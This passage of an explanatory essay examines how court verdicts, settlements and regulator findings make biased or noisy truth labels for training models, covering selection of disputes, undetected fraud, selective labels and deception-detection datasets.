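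The change affects how a developer should read older records. For more than fifty years, a defendant's silence after an SEC settlement was not evidence either way, because the SEC required it as a condition of settling. News archives from that period contain the SEC's accusations in detail and comparatively few public replies from the people who settled. New denials will add the defendants' side, but a company facing shareholder lawsuits has good reason to deny everything, whether or not the accusations are true.

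Other regulators require an admission. Under the European Commission's settlement procedure for cartels (groups of rival firms that secretly fix prices or share out customers), a company must acknowledge its part in the cartel to receive a 10% reduction in its fine. This produces a better record than an order with no admission, but it also creates the same incentive as a plea bargain, though 10% is a much smaller reduction than most American defendants receive.

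### Contested agency findings

When a company fights a case, its lawyers can challenge the evidence, and the result is much closer to a trial verdict. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that people have the right to a jury when the SEC seeks financial penalties for fraud, which limited agencies' power to judge their own cases. Courts also review agency decisions, but for many factual findings they ask only whether a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion on the evidence, so they may uphold a finding they would not have made themselves.

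A contested finding can take many years to become final. In May 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position. The Commission found that Intel had given computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of certain chips from Intel, and had paid some of them to delay or limit products containing chips from its rival AMD. The EU's General Court upheld the whole decision in 2014. In 2017 the higher Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the General Court had not properly examined Intel's arguments about whether the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor.

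The General Court reviewed the case again and, in January 2022, annulled the part of the decision about rebates and the entire fine, because the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete and contained errors. The Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2024. The finding about payments to delay AMD products remained in force, and in 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of about €376 million for those payments, which the General Court later reduced.

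A dataset compiled in 2015 would have marked "Intel's rebates illegally harmed competition" as true, because the Commission had reached that finding and a court had upheld it. After 2022 that label had no support. Changing it to "false" would also have been a mistake, because the judges found that the Commission had failed to prove its case, not that the rebates were harmless. The claim "Intel paid computer makers to delay AMD products" remained supported throughout. That finding was mostly about what Intel did, while the annulled one depended on predicting how a hypothetical competitor would have fared.

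### Statements that these records can support

Each type of record can support a "true" label for some statement, though often a more modest one than its headline suggests:

| Record | Statement it supports | Statement that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guilty plea | The defendant admitted the offence in court | The defendant committed the offence |
| *Alford* or no-contest plea | The court convicted the defendant, who did not admit guilt | The defendant committed the offence |
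| Civil settlement | The parties ended the claim on these terms | The defendant was at fault |
| Consent order without an admission | The regulator made these allegations, and the company accepted these penalties | The allegations are true |
| Settlement with an admission | The company admitted these particular facts | The facts are as the company admitted |
| Contested finding, after all appeals | The agency found that the company did these things, and the finding survived | The conduct had the effects that the agency described |

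The other evidence is sometimes easy to find. A plea to drunk driving usually comes with a breath or blood test, and a drug conviction may come with a laboratory report. A label on the conduct itself can be quite reliable in those cases. An admission is also more convincing when it contains details that investigators could check and had not already supplied, such as where the defendant hid a weapon. Vasquez's confession would have failed that test, because he gave the wrong murder method until a detective corrected him.

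For corporate settlements, a developer could look for specific facts that the company's own documents establish, such as the date of a payment or the text of an email. These are much safer to label than a conclusion about intent. In the Citigroup case, nobody seriously disputed that the bank sold investors a $1 billion fund, but the settlement did not resolve whether the bank deceived them.

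## Which cases ever reach a finding

A developer who wanted the most reliable labels could discard pleas, settlements and consent orders and keep only contested findings. Those labels might well be more accurate, but they would cover an unusual set of cases. Most disputes never reach trial, officials never learn of much wrongdoing, and neither gap is random. A model trained on accurate findings can therefore still learn false things about cases that never led to a finding.

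### Why doubtful cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, a 1982 working paper by Priest and Klein, models which disputes go to trial. It was published in 1984 and became one of the most cited legal articles. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and reviews the research that followed.

Suppose all disputes of one kind, such as negligence claims, are arranged along a line by how careless the defendant was, and one point marks the legal standard. The court never makes a mistake, so the claimant wins whenever the defendant was more careless than the standard allows. Both sides know the standard, but neither knows exactly where the case lies. Each side estimates the case's position with some random error and uses that estimate to work out the probability that the claimant will win.

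Let Pp be the claimant's estimate of that probability and Pd the defendant's. Let J be the sum at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling. They go to trial when

Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides together $30,000 more than a settlement. They will go to trial only if the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. If the claimant thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, the claimant's estimate is 50%. If the defendant thinks it lies one standard deviation (a typical error) to the careful side of that standard, the defendant's estimate is 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial.

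If both estimates of the defendant's carelessness move two standard deviations towards the careful end, the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning falls to 2.2% and the defendant's falls to 0.1%. The gap is about 2 points, so they settle. They now agree about who would win, even though they disagree as much as before about how careless the defendant was.

Tried cases therefore cluster around the legal standard. Suppose 1,000 disputes include 700 clear wins for the claimant, 100 clear wins for the defendant, and 200 close cases that split evenly. If only the close cases go to trial, claimants win half of the trials, even though 80% of all claims were justified. Every label from those trials would be correct, but a model that used them to estimate how often claims are justified would be 30 percentage points too low.

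Courts make mistakes, and probably make more of them in close cases, where judges and juries disagree far more often. A developer who keeps only contested findings gets the benefit of a proper hearing but also selects the questions that courts find hardest.

### How far the prediction holds

Priest and Klein's article is best known for predicting that claimants will win about 50% of trials. It supported this with graphs and informal argument. Lee and Klerman published the first formal proofs in 2016, showing that the win rate approaches 50% as both sides' predictions become more accurate, if both have the same amount at stake. In that limit, neither the location of the legal standard nor the mix of disputes affects the win rate.

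In the limit, where parties predict outcomes perfectly, no case would go to trial. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to this limit, because only about 1% of cases reached trial and they assumed the rest had settled. But judges end many cases by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two thirds, and report that rates elsewhere are often 20% or lower.

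The condition of equal stakes also fails in many kinds of case. A doctor who loses a malpractice trial may lose patients as well as money, so the doctor has more reason than the claimant to settle a claim that might succeed. Claimants should then win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial. Doctors also tend to know more than their patients about what went wrong. If a patient makes one final settlement offer before trial, doctors who know they were careless are more likely to accept it than doctors who know they were careful. The economist Steven Shavell proved that when one side knows more than the other, any win rate at trial is possible.

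The evidence supports selection much better than it supports the 50% rule. Nearly all studies of win rates find some other figure, although Joel Waldfogel found rates very close to 50% where few cases went to trial. The best direct test comes from medical malpractice, where David Studdert and Michelle Mello found that trials resolved 10% of claims involving a medical error and 23% of the others. The physicians who reviewed malpractice files found an injury caused by error in 62% of all the claims, but in only 44% of those that went to a verdict. Even if every verdict had been right, a model trained on the verdicts would have underestimated how often such claims were justified.

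Selection varies in strength, so a developer cannot apply the same correction to all civil judgments. In a set of New York City cases, Helland, Klerman and Lee found that settlements closely matched what claimants could expect from a trial, which suggests little or no selection. Win rates are still somewhat informative. Siegelman and Donohue expected workers to bring weaker discrimination claims in recessions, when new jobs are scarce, and found that workers won a smaller share of their trials in those years.

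### Wrongdoing that nobody detects

A settled lawsuit at least shows that somebody complained. To estimate how much misconduct leaves no sign, researchers need an event that exposes it for reasons unrelated to the misconduct.

The collapse of Enron, an American energy company, was such an event. Its accounting scandal in late 2001 destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose clients had included about a fifth of large listed American companies. Those clients needed new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, as did journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

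They assumed that misconduct had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. The share of misconduct that normally comes to light is then

detection rate = rate of exposure at other companies ÷ rate of exposure at former Andersen clients.

The published totals imply 117 restatements, in which a company corrects its past accounts for more than a clerical error, among the other companies (4.9%) and 51 among the former Andersen clients (14.4%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a detection rate of 34%. The detection rate for securities fraud that auditors exposed was 29%, based on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures gives 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were engaged in alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues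 therefore estimate that about 10% were engaged in such fraud, whether or not it came to light, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

Andersen's clients don't appear to have been more prone to misconduct than other companies. They looked no worse on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting before the scandal, and the gap in exposure largely disappeared in 2004–2006. If the new auditors missed some misconduct, the true detection rate is lower than a third.

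The method could also overstate hidden fraud. The companies settled these fraud cases, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive, and a restatement may correct an honest mistake. A new auditor afraid of missing the next Enron might have changed a doubtful figure that another careful auditor would have accepted. The method would count that change as misconduct that normally stays hidden. The one-third figure is therefore better evidence about accounting problems than about intentional deception.

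Detection also depends on who stands to gain from it. The estimated detection rate for securities fraud lawsuits was 47% at companies with more than $750 million in assets and 29% at smaller ones, where the lawyers who bring such suits stand to earn less. The SEC doesn't have the budget to pursue every fraud. From 2001 to 2014, it issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, compared with about 220 securities class actions a year.

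Official crime figures have the same gap. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys households about crimes, including those not reported to the police. For 2019, it estimated that police learned of about 41% of violent crimes and 33% of property crimes. According to the FBI, police that year cleared 46% of the violent crimes they knew about and 17% of the property crimes, usually by arresting and charging someone. Multiplying these rates suggests police cleared about 19% of all violent crimes and 6% of all property crimes. This estimate is rough because the two agencies count somewhat different offences. A cleared case may also end without a conviction. In England and Wales, about 6% of the crimes that police recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge or summons.

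Reporting also varies by crime. In the 2019 survey, victims reported about 80% of car thefts to police, which insurers generally expect, but only about a third of rapes and sexual assaults.

### Why "no finding" cannot mean "false"

Suppose 100 of 1,000 large companies commit fraud in a given year and 33 of them are caught. A developer labels "this company committed fraud" as true for those 33 and false for the other 967. The "false" labels are right for 900 companies and wrong for 67, so they are 93% accurate, but two thirds of the fraudulent companies are mislabeled. A model trained on this data would put the average chance of fraud at 3.3% instead of 10%.

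Detection depends on company size, which can distort how a model ranks companies by risk. The model could still rank them correctly if detection were unrelated to anything it could observe. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 large companies and 100 of 1,000 small ones commit fraud. At the detection rates of 47% and 29%, the data will contain 47 fraud labels for large companies and 29 for small ones, so the model will learn that large companies are about 1.6 times as likely to commit fraud. This systematic label noise arises even if every finding is correct.

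Labels based on criminal convictions would have the same fault. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, they will probably make more drug arrests there even if residents of both use drugs equally often.

Cases without a finding can be left out of the training data instead of being labeled "false". This avoids the wrong labels, but the model then learns only from cases that officials chose to pursue.

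### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant will come back to court. The court learns whether that prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant.

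A judge might see 100 defendants who look identical on paper, release 50 whose relatives came to support them, and detain the other 50. Of those released, 10 miss their court date, while 30 of those detained would have missed it. A model trained on the paperwork and outcomes of the released defendants would predict that 20% of such defendants miss court, although 40% of the full group would have done so if released. Testing the model on other released defendants would not expose the mistake, because the test data would also leave out those who were detained.

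Lenders face the problem too, since they learn whether people repay only if they approve the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy for all applicants. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have known a version of the problem as verification bias since at least 1983. It arises when doctors give only some patients the definitive test for a disease.

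Legal findings fit the pattern because a suspect gets a verdict only if a prosecutor brings a charge. But an uncharged suspect still either committed the crime or didn't, and later evidence may show which. With a detained defendant, there is no such fact to discover, because the defendant never had the chance to miss court.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences to compare a model's decisions with judges' decisions, in a method they called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 10 the model rates as riskiest. The researcher then compares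 how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did.

The comparison is fair even if the judges noticed things that the model could not. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also used the assignment of judges to show that an algorithm could improve on bail decisions. But contraction provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

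Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, tried to fill that gap using New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge did, but some released 85% or more. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct was 28% for judges who released 70% of defendants and 30% for those who released 80%, a straight line would give 34% for a judge who released everyone.

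Correcting for selection in this way reduced the model's mean squared error, a standard measure of how far off predictions are, by about 12.5%. The gain depends on the trend continuing beyond the judges the researchers could observe. The correction accounts for the judges' decisions but not undetected crime, because the measure of misconduct includes rearrest, which depends on what the police notice.

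The New York figures also show how little anyone can conclude without such assumptions. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released, or about 22% of all defendants, missed court or were rearrested. If everyone had been released, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 22% (if none of the detained defendants would have done the same) to 50% (if all of them would have). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on the harder question of how far algorithms could improve on human decisions. When judges act on information missing from the records, the data give only a range. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that officials' choices are effectively random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

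Other recent methods depend on similar assumptions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) models the missing outcomes and gives extra weight to the kinds of case that officials seldom let anyone observe. It also adjusts for differences between the population that supplied the data and the one where the model will be used. The key assumption looks doubtful for legal findings, because prosecutors often drop cases for reasons the public record omits, such as a frightened witness.

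*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies how to predict patients' neurological recovery. Where treatment decisions prevented anyone from observing whether a patient would have recovered, the researchers used experts' guesses, and they evaluated those cases separately from cases with known outcomes. A developer could similarly ask retired investigators to judge a sample of dropped cases, as long as the data marked their answers as opinions.

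In principle, a developer could also compare lenient and strict prosecutors. If an office assigned cases at random, the conviction rates of prosecutors who charged nearly everyone would suggest how often courts would have convicted the suspects whom others let go. This would still only estimate verdicts, including any wrong ones, and it would miss crimes that nobody reported. Victim surveys can estimate how many crimes go unreported, but they can't be used to label a claim that a particular person committed one.

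## Models already trained on court and regulator labels

Researchers have trained models on legal findings for more than a decade, to detect lies, flag accounting fraud and predict rulings. These models do narrower jobs than a general language model, but they are the best available evidence of what happens when legal findings are used as training labels. Their scores can mislead when the test labels also come from courts, because a model that repeats a court's mistake scores higher than one that gets the facts right.

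### Lies in Italian courtrooms

Italian law makes it a crime to give false testimony, or to accuse someone of a crime while knowing that they are innocent. When a court convicts someone of either offence, its judgment sets out the lies. *DeCour* (Fornaciari and Poesio, 2012) used these judgments to label what the speakers had said at the earlier hearings where they lied.

The collection covers 35 hearings in four courts and contains 3,015 utterances, with 945 labelled "false", 1,202 "true" and 868 "uncertain". These labels are much more precise than an ordinary verdict because the judgments identify particular lies. But the judgments do not cover the transcripts line by line, so annotators had to work out what they implied for each utterance. When three annotators separately labelled about 600 utterances, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.57. Turning findings into labels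 therefore added errors even where the court was right.

In DeCour, "false" means that the speaker lied. A witness who honestly misremembers the colour of a car has committed no crime, so the label combines findings about the car's colour and the witness's belief. DeCour is therefore a rare source of court labels for honesty as well as truthfulness, though a court can't observe a belief any more directly than a labeller can.

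All 31 speakers in DeCour were eventually convicted of lying, so the collection excludes hearings of people who were acquitted. A model trained on DeCour can learn how convicted liars sound when they lie and when they don't, but its training data includes no witness who told the truth throughout.

In *On the Use of Homogenous Sets of Subjects in Deceptive Language Analysis* (2012), the same two researchers trained a classifier on 20 hearings from Bologna and Bolzano and tested it on nine from Trento. The classifier used the length of each utterance, the kinds of words in it and common word sequences. It correctly sorted 66% of the utterances into false and not false, compared with 55% for labelling every utterance not false. Of the 73 utterances it flagged as false, 59 were false, but it missed 131 of the 190 false utterances in the test set.

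Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, dropped the uncertain utterances and tested 13 language models, all of them well behind today's best. The highest score on DeCour was 72, on a scale where 100 is perfect. (The scale is the F1 score, which takes account of both missed lies and false alarms.)

Both studies took their test labels from the Italian judgments, and neither had independent evidence of who had lied. A witness wrongly convicted of false testimony would count as a liar in both the training data and the test.

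### The trial videos

The most widely used dataset of courtroom lies has 121 video clips, which Verónica Pérez-Rosas and others released in 2015. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) counts 61 deceptive clips and 60 truthful ones, from 21 women and 35 men. The clips average about 28 seconds.

The labels come mostly from verdicts. A companion study, *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015), explains that a defendant's clip is labelled deceptive if the jury convicted, and truthful if the jury acquitted or the defendant was later exonerated. A witness's clip is labelled truthful if a police investigation confirmed what the witness said. *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues) adds that testimony in favour of a guilty suspect is labelled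 deceptive.

This rule requires a verdict to establish far more than DeCour does. A jury that convicts someone of murder has not found that every half-minute of the defendant's testimony was a lie, and an acquittal doesn't establish that the defendant told the truth. Under this rule, a clip of Seema Misra denying that she stole from the Post Office would have been labelled deceptive until 2021 and truthful afterwards.

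The truthful clips of exonerated people came from the website of the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. Someone describing a past conviction for such a website talks differently from a defendant under cross-examination, whether or not either is lying. A model could therefore appear to detect lies by learning to tell the two settings apart.

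The first system built on the videos was right 60–75% of the time, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), while people who watched the same material were right 62% of the time. Şen and colleagues later argued that nobody could be certain about the label of each clip, so they gave each speaker one label based on the trial's outcome. Their best system classified 49 of 59 speakers (83%) correctly. It relied partly on human annotators to record facial expressions and gestures, and a fully automatic version reached almost 73%. They say this is a fair test only "with the assumption that the trial outcome is correct".

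Reported accuracies for some later systems reached 99%. In *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, Mambreyan found that models might do well simply by recognizing the speaker's sex. Of the 76 clips of women, 64.5% had the label "lie", compared with 26.7% of the 45 clips of men. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would match 82 of the 121 labels, or 68%.

Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, tested how much this sex bias mattered. They trained a classifier to recognise only the speaker's sex, then had it predict "lie" for women and "truth" for men. With one set of video features, it was right 64.6% of the time, while a classifier trained on the real labels was right 57.4% of the time. The classifier trained on the real labels did better on a measure of how well a model ranks the clips. When they applied leading methods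 to a dataset without this bias, the results were no better than chance.

This is another selection effect. It comes from which clips the researchers happened to find, not from mistaken verdicts.

Scores are also unstable with so few clips. Samaradiwakara and colleagues first tested each model on the transcripts of about a tenth of the clips, so a single clip could change the accuracy by about eight percentage points. One model, DeBERTa, scored 78 on this test but averaged 61 when they repeated it on ten different tenths.

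GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the best average, 78, when its prompt included four labelled examples. Without examples it averaged 54. The researchers chose examples similar to the clip being judged. Since the 121 clips show fewer than 60 people, some of the examples may have been other clips of the same speaker, often with the same label. That could explain much of the improvement even if the model had no skill at detecting lies.

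Almost all of these scores measure how well a model's predictions match verdicts. The partial exceptions are clips of witness statements that police had verified and clips from exoneration cases, many of which probably rest on DNA evidence. Nobody appears to have reported results for those clips separately. Because nearly all of them are truthful, separate results could show only how often a model wrongly labels an honest speaker as deceptive.

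### Do court labels lower accuracy?

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on detecting lies from words alone. The combined results of 3,653 models gave an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Transcripts of the trial videos appeared in 24 of the reports, making them the second most reused dataset in the field.

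They also sorted the studies by how the researchers knew who was lying, and estimated the accuracy of each group after adjusting for other differences between the studies:

| Basis of the label | Example | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | People describe a video that the researchers can watch | 82.2% |
| Assigned but not verifiable | The researchers tell people to write a false opinion | 87.9% |
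| Inferred from a plausible source | Judges' decisions | 77.0% |
| Inferred from a weak source | Other people's impressions | 12.8% |

The last figure is far below chance and probably means little. Nearly all the studies in that group used material from the internet, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source.

Accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower with labels inferred from sources such as judges' decisions than with verifiable labels. Loconte and colleagues think this is consistent with label noise, and the arithmetic is plausible. If 8% of the labels were wrong at random, a detector that is right 82.2% of the time would match about 77% of them, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

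But the gap doesn't show that 8% of such labels are wrong, or even that label noise caused it, because the groups contain different people telling different lies. A defendant who has rehearsed an answer with a lawyer may be harder to catch lying than a student describing a video, and real witnesses mix true and false details in the same sentence. The third group also includes sources other than courts. To isolate the effect of label noise, researchers would need to label the same statements twice, once from verdicts and once from verified evidence.

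The table is also a reason not to measure label quality by model accuracy, because accuracy was higher with unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones. An experiment that tells people to lie may produce unusually obvious lies, much as the imbalance between men and women made the trial videos easier to classify. Bad labels can also raise a model's score if their errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

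Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset, and that large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models. Their literature search ended in March 2025, so these findings are weak evidence about current models.

### Cues that do not carry over

The DeFaBel studies are evidence that liars don't all give themselves away in the same way, at least in writing. If they did, a lie detector trained on court labels would be more useful. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) analysed 1,031 German texts in which people argued, at researchers' request, for a statement such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. The writers then said whether they believed the statement. A text counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe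 the statement, whether or not it was true.

This design separates dishonesty from falsehood, which court labels usually mix. The researchers tested 128 signs of lying that psychologists had proposed, such as shorter texts, simpler sentences and fewer uses of "I". None had a statistically significant link with deception after they corrected for the number of tests. Language models did no better than guessing.

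One weakness was that writing an argument might change the writer's mind. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, therefore collected new texts in German and English from people who committed themselves to a belief before writing. Again, no cue was significant. In four older English datasets, some cues were significant, but not in a consistent direction. A measure of how authentic the writing sounds correlated with truthfulness in two datasets of opinions, but with deception in a dataset of everyday statements and another of personal plans. Models that did well on some of the older datasets fell to near chance on the new texts.

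The large language models in the 2025 study tended to call most texts truthful, and their explanations often cited factual correctness. They treated honesty and truthfulness as the same thing, and labels from ordinary verdicts would not correct that.

These writers risked nothing by lying, while a defendant may face decades in prison. Fear could make the signs of lying clearer, so DeFaBel does not rule out a detector that works in court. But it makes it harder to assume that a model that scores well on one set of trials has learned something general about lying.

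Researchers can test lie detectors against the facts, but the work is slow. Fitzpatrick and Bachenko (2012), in *Building a Data Collection for Deception Research*, checked individual claims in police statements, a legal deposition and testimony to Congress. For example, Jeffrey Skilling, a former head of Enron, told Congress that he had not been required to approve certain transactions. The minutes of a board committee recorded that he and two colleagues approved all of them, so Fitzpatrick and Bachenko labelled his claim "false". In 35,090 words, they could verify only 184 claims, about one for every 190 words. Their sources included court judgments, and they warned that any of these could be faulty.

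### Accounting fraud

When the SEC takes action over a company's accounts, it usually publishes an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release. Researchers have turned these releases into a standard dataset in which each row covers one company in one year. A row is labeled "fraud" if the SEC alleged that the company misstated its accounts for that year, and "no fraud" otherwise. Many of the "fraud" labels therefore rest on settlements without an admission, and undetected frauds are labeled "no fraud".

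The best-known machine-learning model of this kind comes from *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020). Earlier models mostly used financial ratios that accountants expected to be informative. Bao and colleagues gave theirs 28 raw figures from the annual accounts, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, and let it find useful combinations.

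Fewer than 1% of the rows are labeled "fraud", so a model could be more than 99% accurate by predicting "no fraud" for every row. Bao and colleagues therefore used RUSBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees. For each tree, it randomly discards most of the "no fraud" rows, so that the frauds are no longer a tiny minority. It also gives extra weight to rows that the earlier trees got wrong.

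They tested the model on the years 2003–2008. For each test year, they trained it only on earlier years and left a gap before the test year, because frauds take about two years to come to light. Given a random row labeled "fraud" and a random row without that label, the model ranked the first as more suspicious 72.5% of the time. The better of two earlier models did so 67.2% of the time.

The model's ranking is useful for deciding whom to investigate first, but it is far from a truth label. Even among the 1% of companies that the model rated most suspicious, the great majority had no enforcement release. The test counts these companies as false alarms, although some may have committed fraud that the SEC never found.

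A dispute followed over frauds that last several years. Suppose a company inflates its sales from 1999 to 2004, and the SEC acts in 2006. If the training data mark 1999–2001 as fraud, the model may flag the company in 2003 because its accounts resemble those earlier rows. This would count as a correct detection, though the model may only have recognised the company without having learned much about fraud at other companies. An investigator in 2003 would not have had those fraud labels, because the SEC had not yet acted.

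Bao and colleagues knew about this problem and tried to prevent it by changing the training labels in such cases to "no fraud". In a 2021 critique in the journal *Econ Journal Watch*, Stephen Walker argued that their code treated some continuing frauds as separate cases and so did not change the labels for those frauds. In a related paper, *A Needle Found*, Walker concluded that machine learning did not significantly improve on a simple search for companies with fast-growing sales. Bao and colleagues replied to the critique and published an erratum to their article in 2022.

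The remedy matters more for truth labels than the disagreement over code. The remedy deliberately marks years of alleged fraud as "no fraud", because that is what a person would have seen at the time. This makes the test more realistic but the training labels less accurate. Leaving those years out would avoid the false labels but remove some ordinary-looking years from the data.

Newer models use companies' written text as well as their figures. Bhattacharya and Mickovic (2024), in *Accounting fraud detection using contextual language learning*, trained a language model on the section of the annual report where managers discuss results. They reported that it found three times as many fraudulent company-years as a leading model based on figures, for the same number of investigations. Other researchers have changed the label. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning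 to detect misstatements*, looked for all material misstatements, a broader category than alleged fraud. A misstatement label is better evidence that the numbers were wrong than that anyone intended to deceive.

The models trained on SEC releases have been tested on other SEC releases. If the SEC pursues some industries harder than others, a model that learned this preference would do better on the test. Arthur Andersen's former clients came under unusual scrutiny after it collapsed, so their labels should be more complete than other companies'. A researcher could partly check for this bias by training a model on releases from before the collapse and comparing how well it ranks those clients with how well it ranks other companies.

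### Predicting judgments

For a model that predicts rulings, the court's decision is the correct label by definition, even if the court was wrong about what happened. A lawyer advising a client wants to know what the judge will decide. Predicting rulings should therefore be the easiest use of legal findings, but most of these models have had an advantage that no lawyer has.

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained a classifier on 584 cases about torture, fair trials and private life. In 79% of cases, it correctly identified whether the court had found a violation, and the section on the facts was especially informative. The researchers did not have the parties' filings, so they used the text of the published judgments with the ruling removed, although news reports described the classifier as an artificial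 judge.

Judges write up the facts while or after deciding the case, and they select the ones that matter for the result. If a tribunal rules that a company dismissed a worker unfairly because the manager never interviewed two witnesses, its account of the facts will probably mention those witnesses. It might have left them out if it had ruled for the company on other grounds. A model can pick up on these choices without being able to judge the dispute from the parties' evidence.

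In *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed more than 150 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found that only about 7% did so. Many of the rest used text written after the court had decided. The largest datasets have the same problem. In CAIL2018, a Chinese collection of more than 2.6 million criminal cases, models have to predict the charge, the relevant law and the sentence from the judgment's own description of the facts.

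Other research suggests that forecasting future rulings is harder than classifying past ones. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, reached an average accuracy of 75% using text from the judgments. When they trained on older cases and tested on later ones, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. A model given only the judges' surnames reached 65%. The 58% to 68% results still relied on text that the court wrote when it already knew the outcome.

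Researchers have tested genuine forecasts mainly on the US Supreme Court. Before the court ruled on the cases of its 2002 term, political scientists and lawyers recorded predictions from a simple statistical model and from legal experts. The model used six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from, and got 75% of the outcomes right, compared with 59% for the experts. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, later correctly predicted 70% of outcomes across two centuries of decisions, using only information available before each one. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the court overturns the lower court's decision in roughly two thirds of the cases it now hears.

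Current language models can read the full briefs and earlier rulings, so they may well do better. Scores on old cases cannot establish this, because a model may have read the decision, or news about it, during training. A fair test needs cases decided after the model's training data ends, or predictions recorded before the decision. Few published scores meet either condition, and there is no well-established accuracy figure for current models on pending cases.

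Tests of judgment prediction all compare models' answers with rulings rather than with what happened, so a high score is no evidence that a model can find the facts. In 2010, a good forecaster would probably have expected the jury to convict Seema Misra, whose conviction was quashed in 2021.

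## What a language model would learn from such labels

A model that forecasts rulings should reproduce the courts' decisions, including their mistakes. A language model trained on legal findings as truth labels is meant to say what happened, but training would still score it on whether it agrees with the findings. The damage from wrong labels depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

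### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a court gets one case in ten wrong at random, regardless of the defendant or the evidence. In 100 cases that look alike, 60 defendants are guilty. The court convicts 54 of them and 4 of the 40 innocent people, so 58% of the labels are "guilty". In another 100 cases, only 30 defendants are guilty. The court convicts 27 of them and 7 of the 70 innocent people, so 34% of the labels are "guilty". The errors move both percentages towards 50%, but neither crosses it.

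If *p* is the true share of guilty defendants and *e* is the error rate, the share of "guilty" labels is

*q* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*.

As long as *e* is below one half, *q* is above 50% exactly when *p* is, so a model that picks the likelier answer will make the same guesses as it would with perfect labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) describes this as a known result for yes-or-no labels, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call the property immunity. With noisy labels, however, the model needs more examples and its probabilities are too close to 50%, although a developer who knew *e* could calculate *p* from *q*.

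Court errors mostly cluster in cases where police planted drugs, the defence never saw a key document, or a witness was certain but wrong.

### One eyewitness, 100 defendants

Suppose juries tried 100 defendants, each on the word of a single eyewitness. The numbers in this example are made up and exaggerated to make the effect easy to see. Real juries are surely better than these.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
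|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Innocent | 35 | 5 | 40 |
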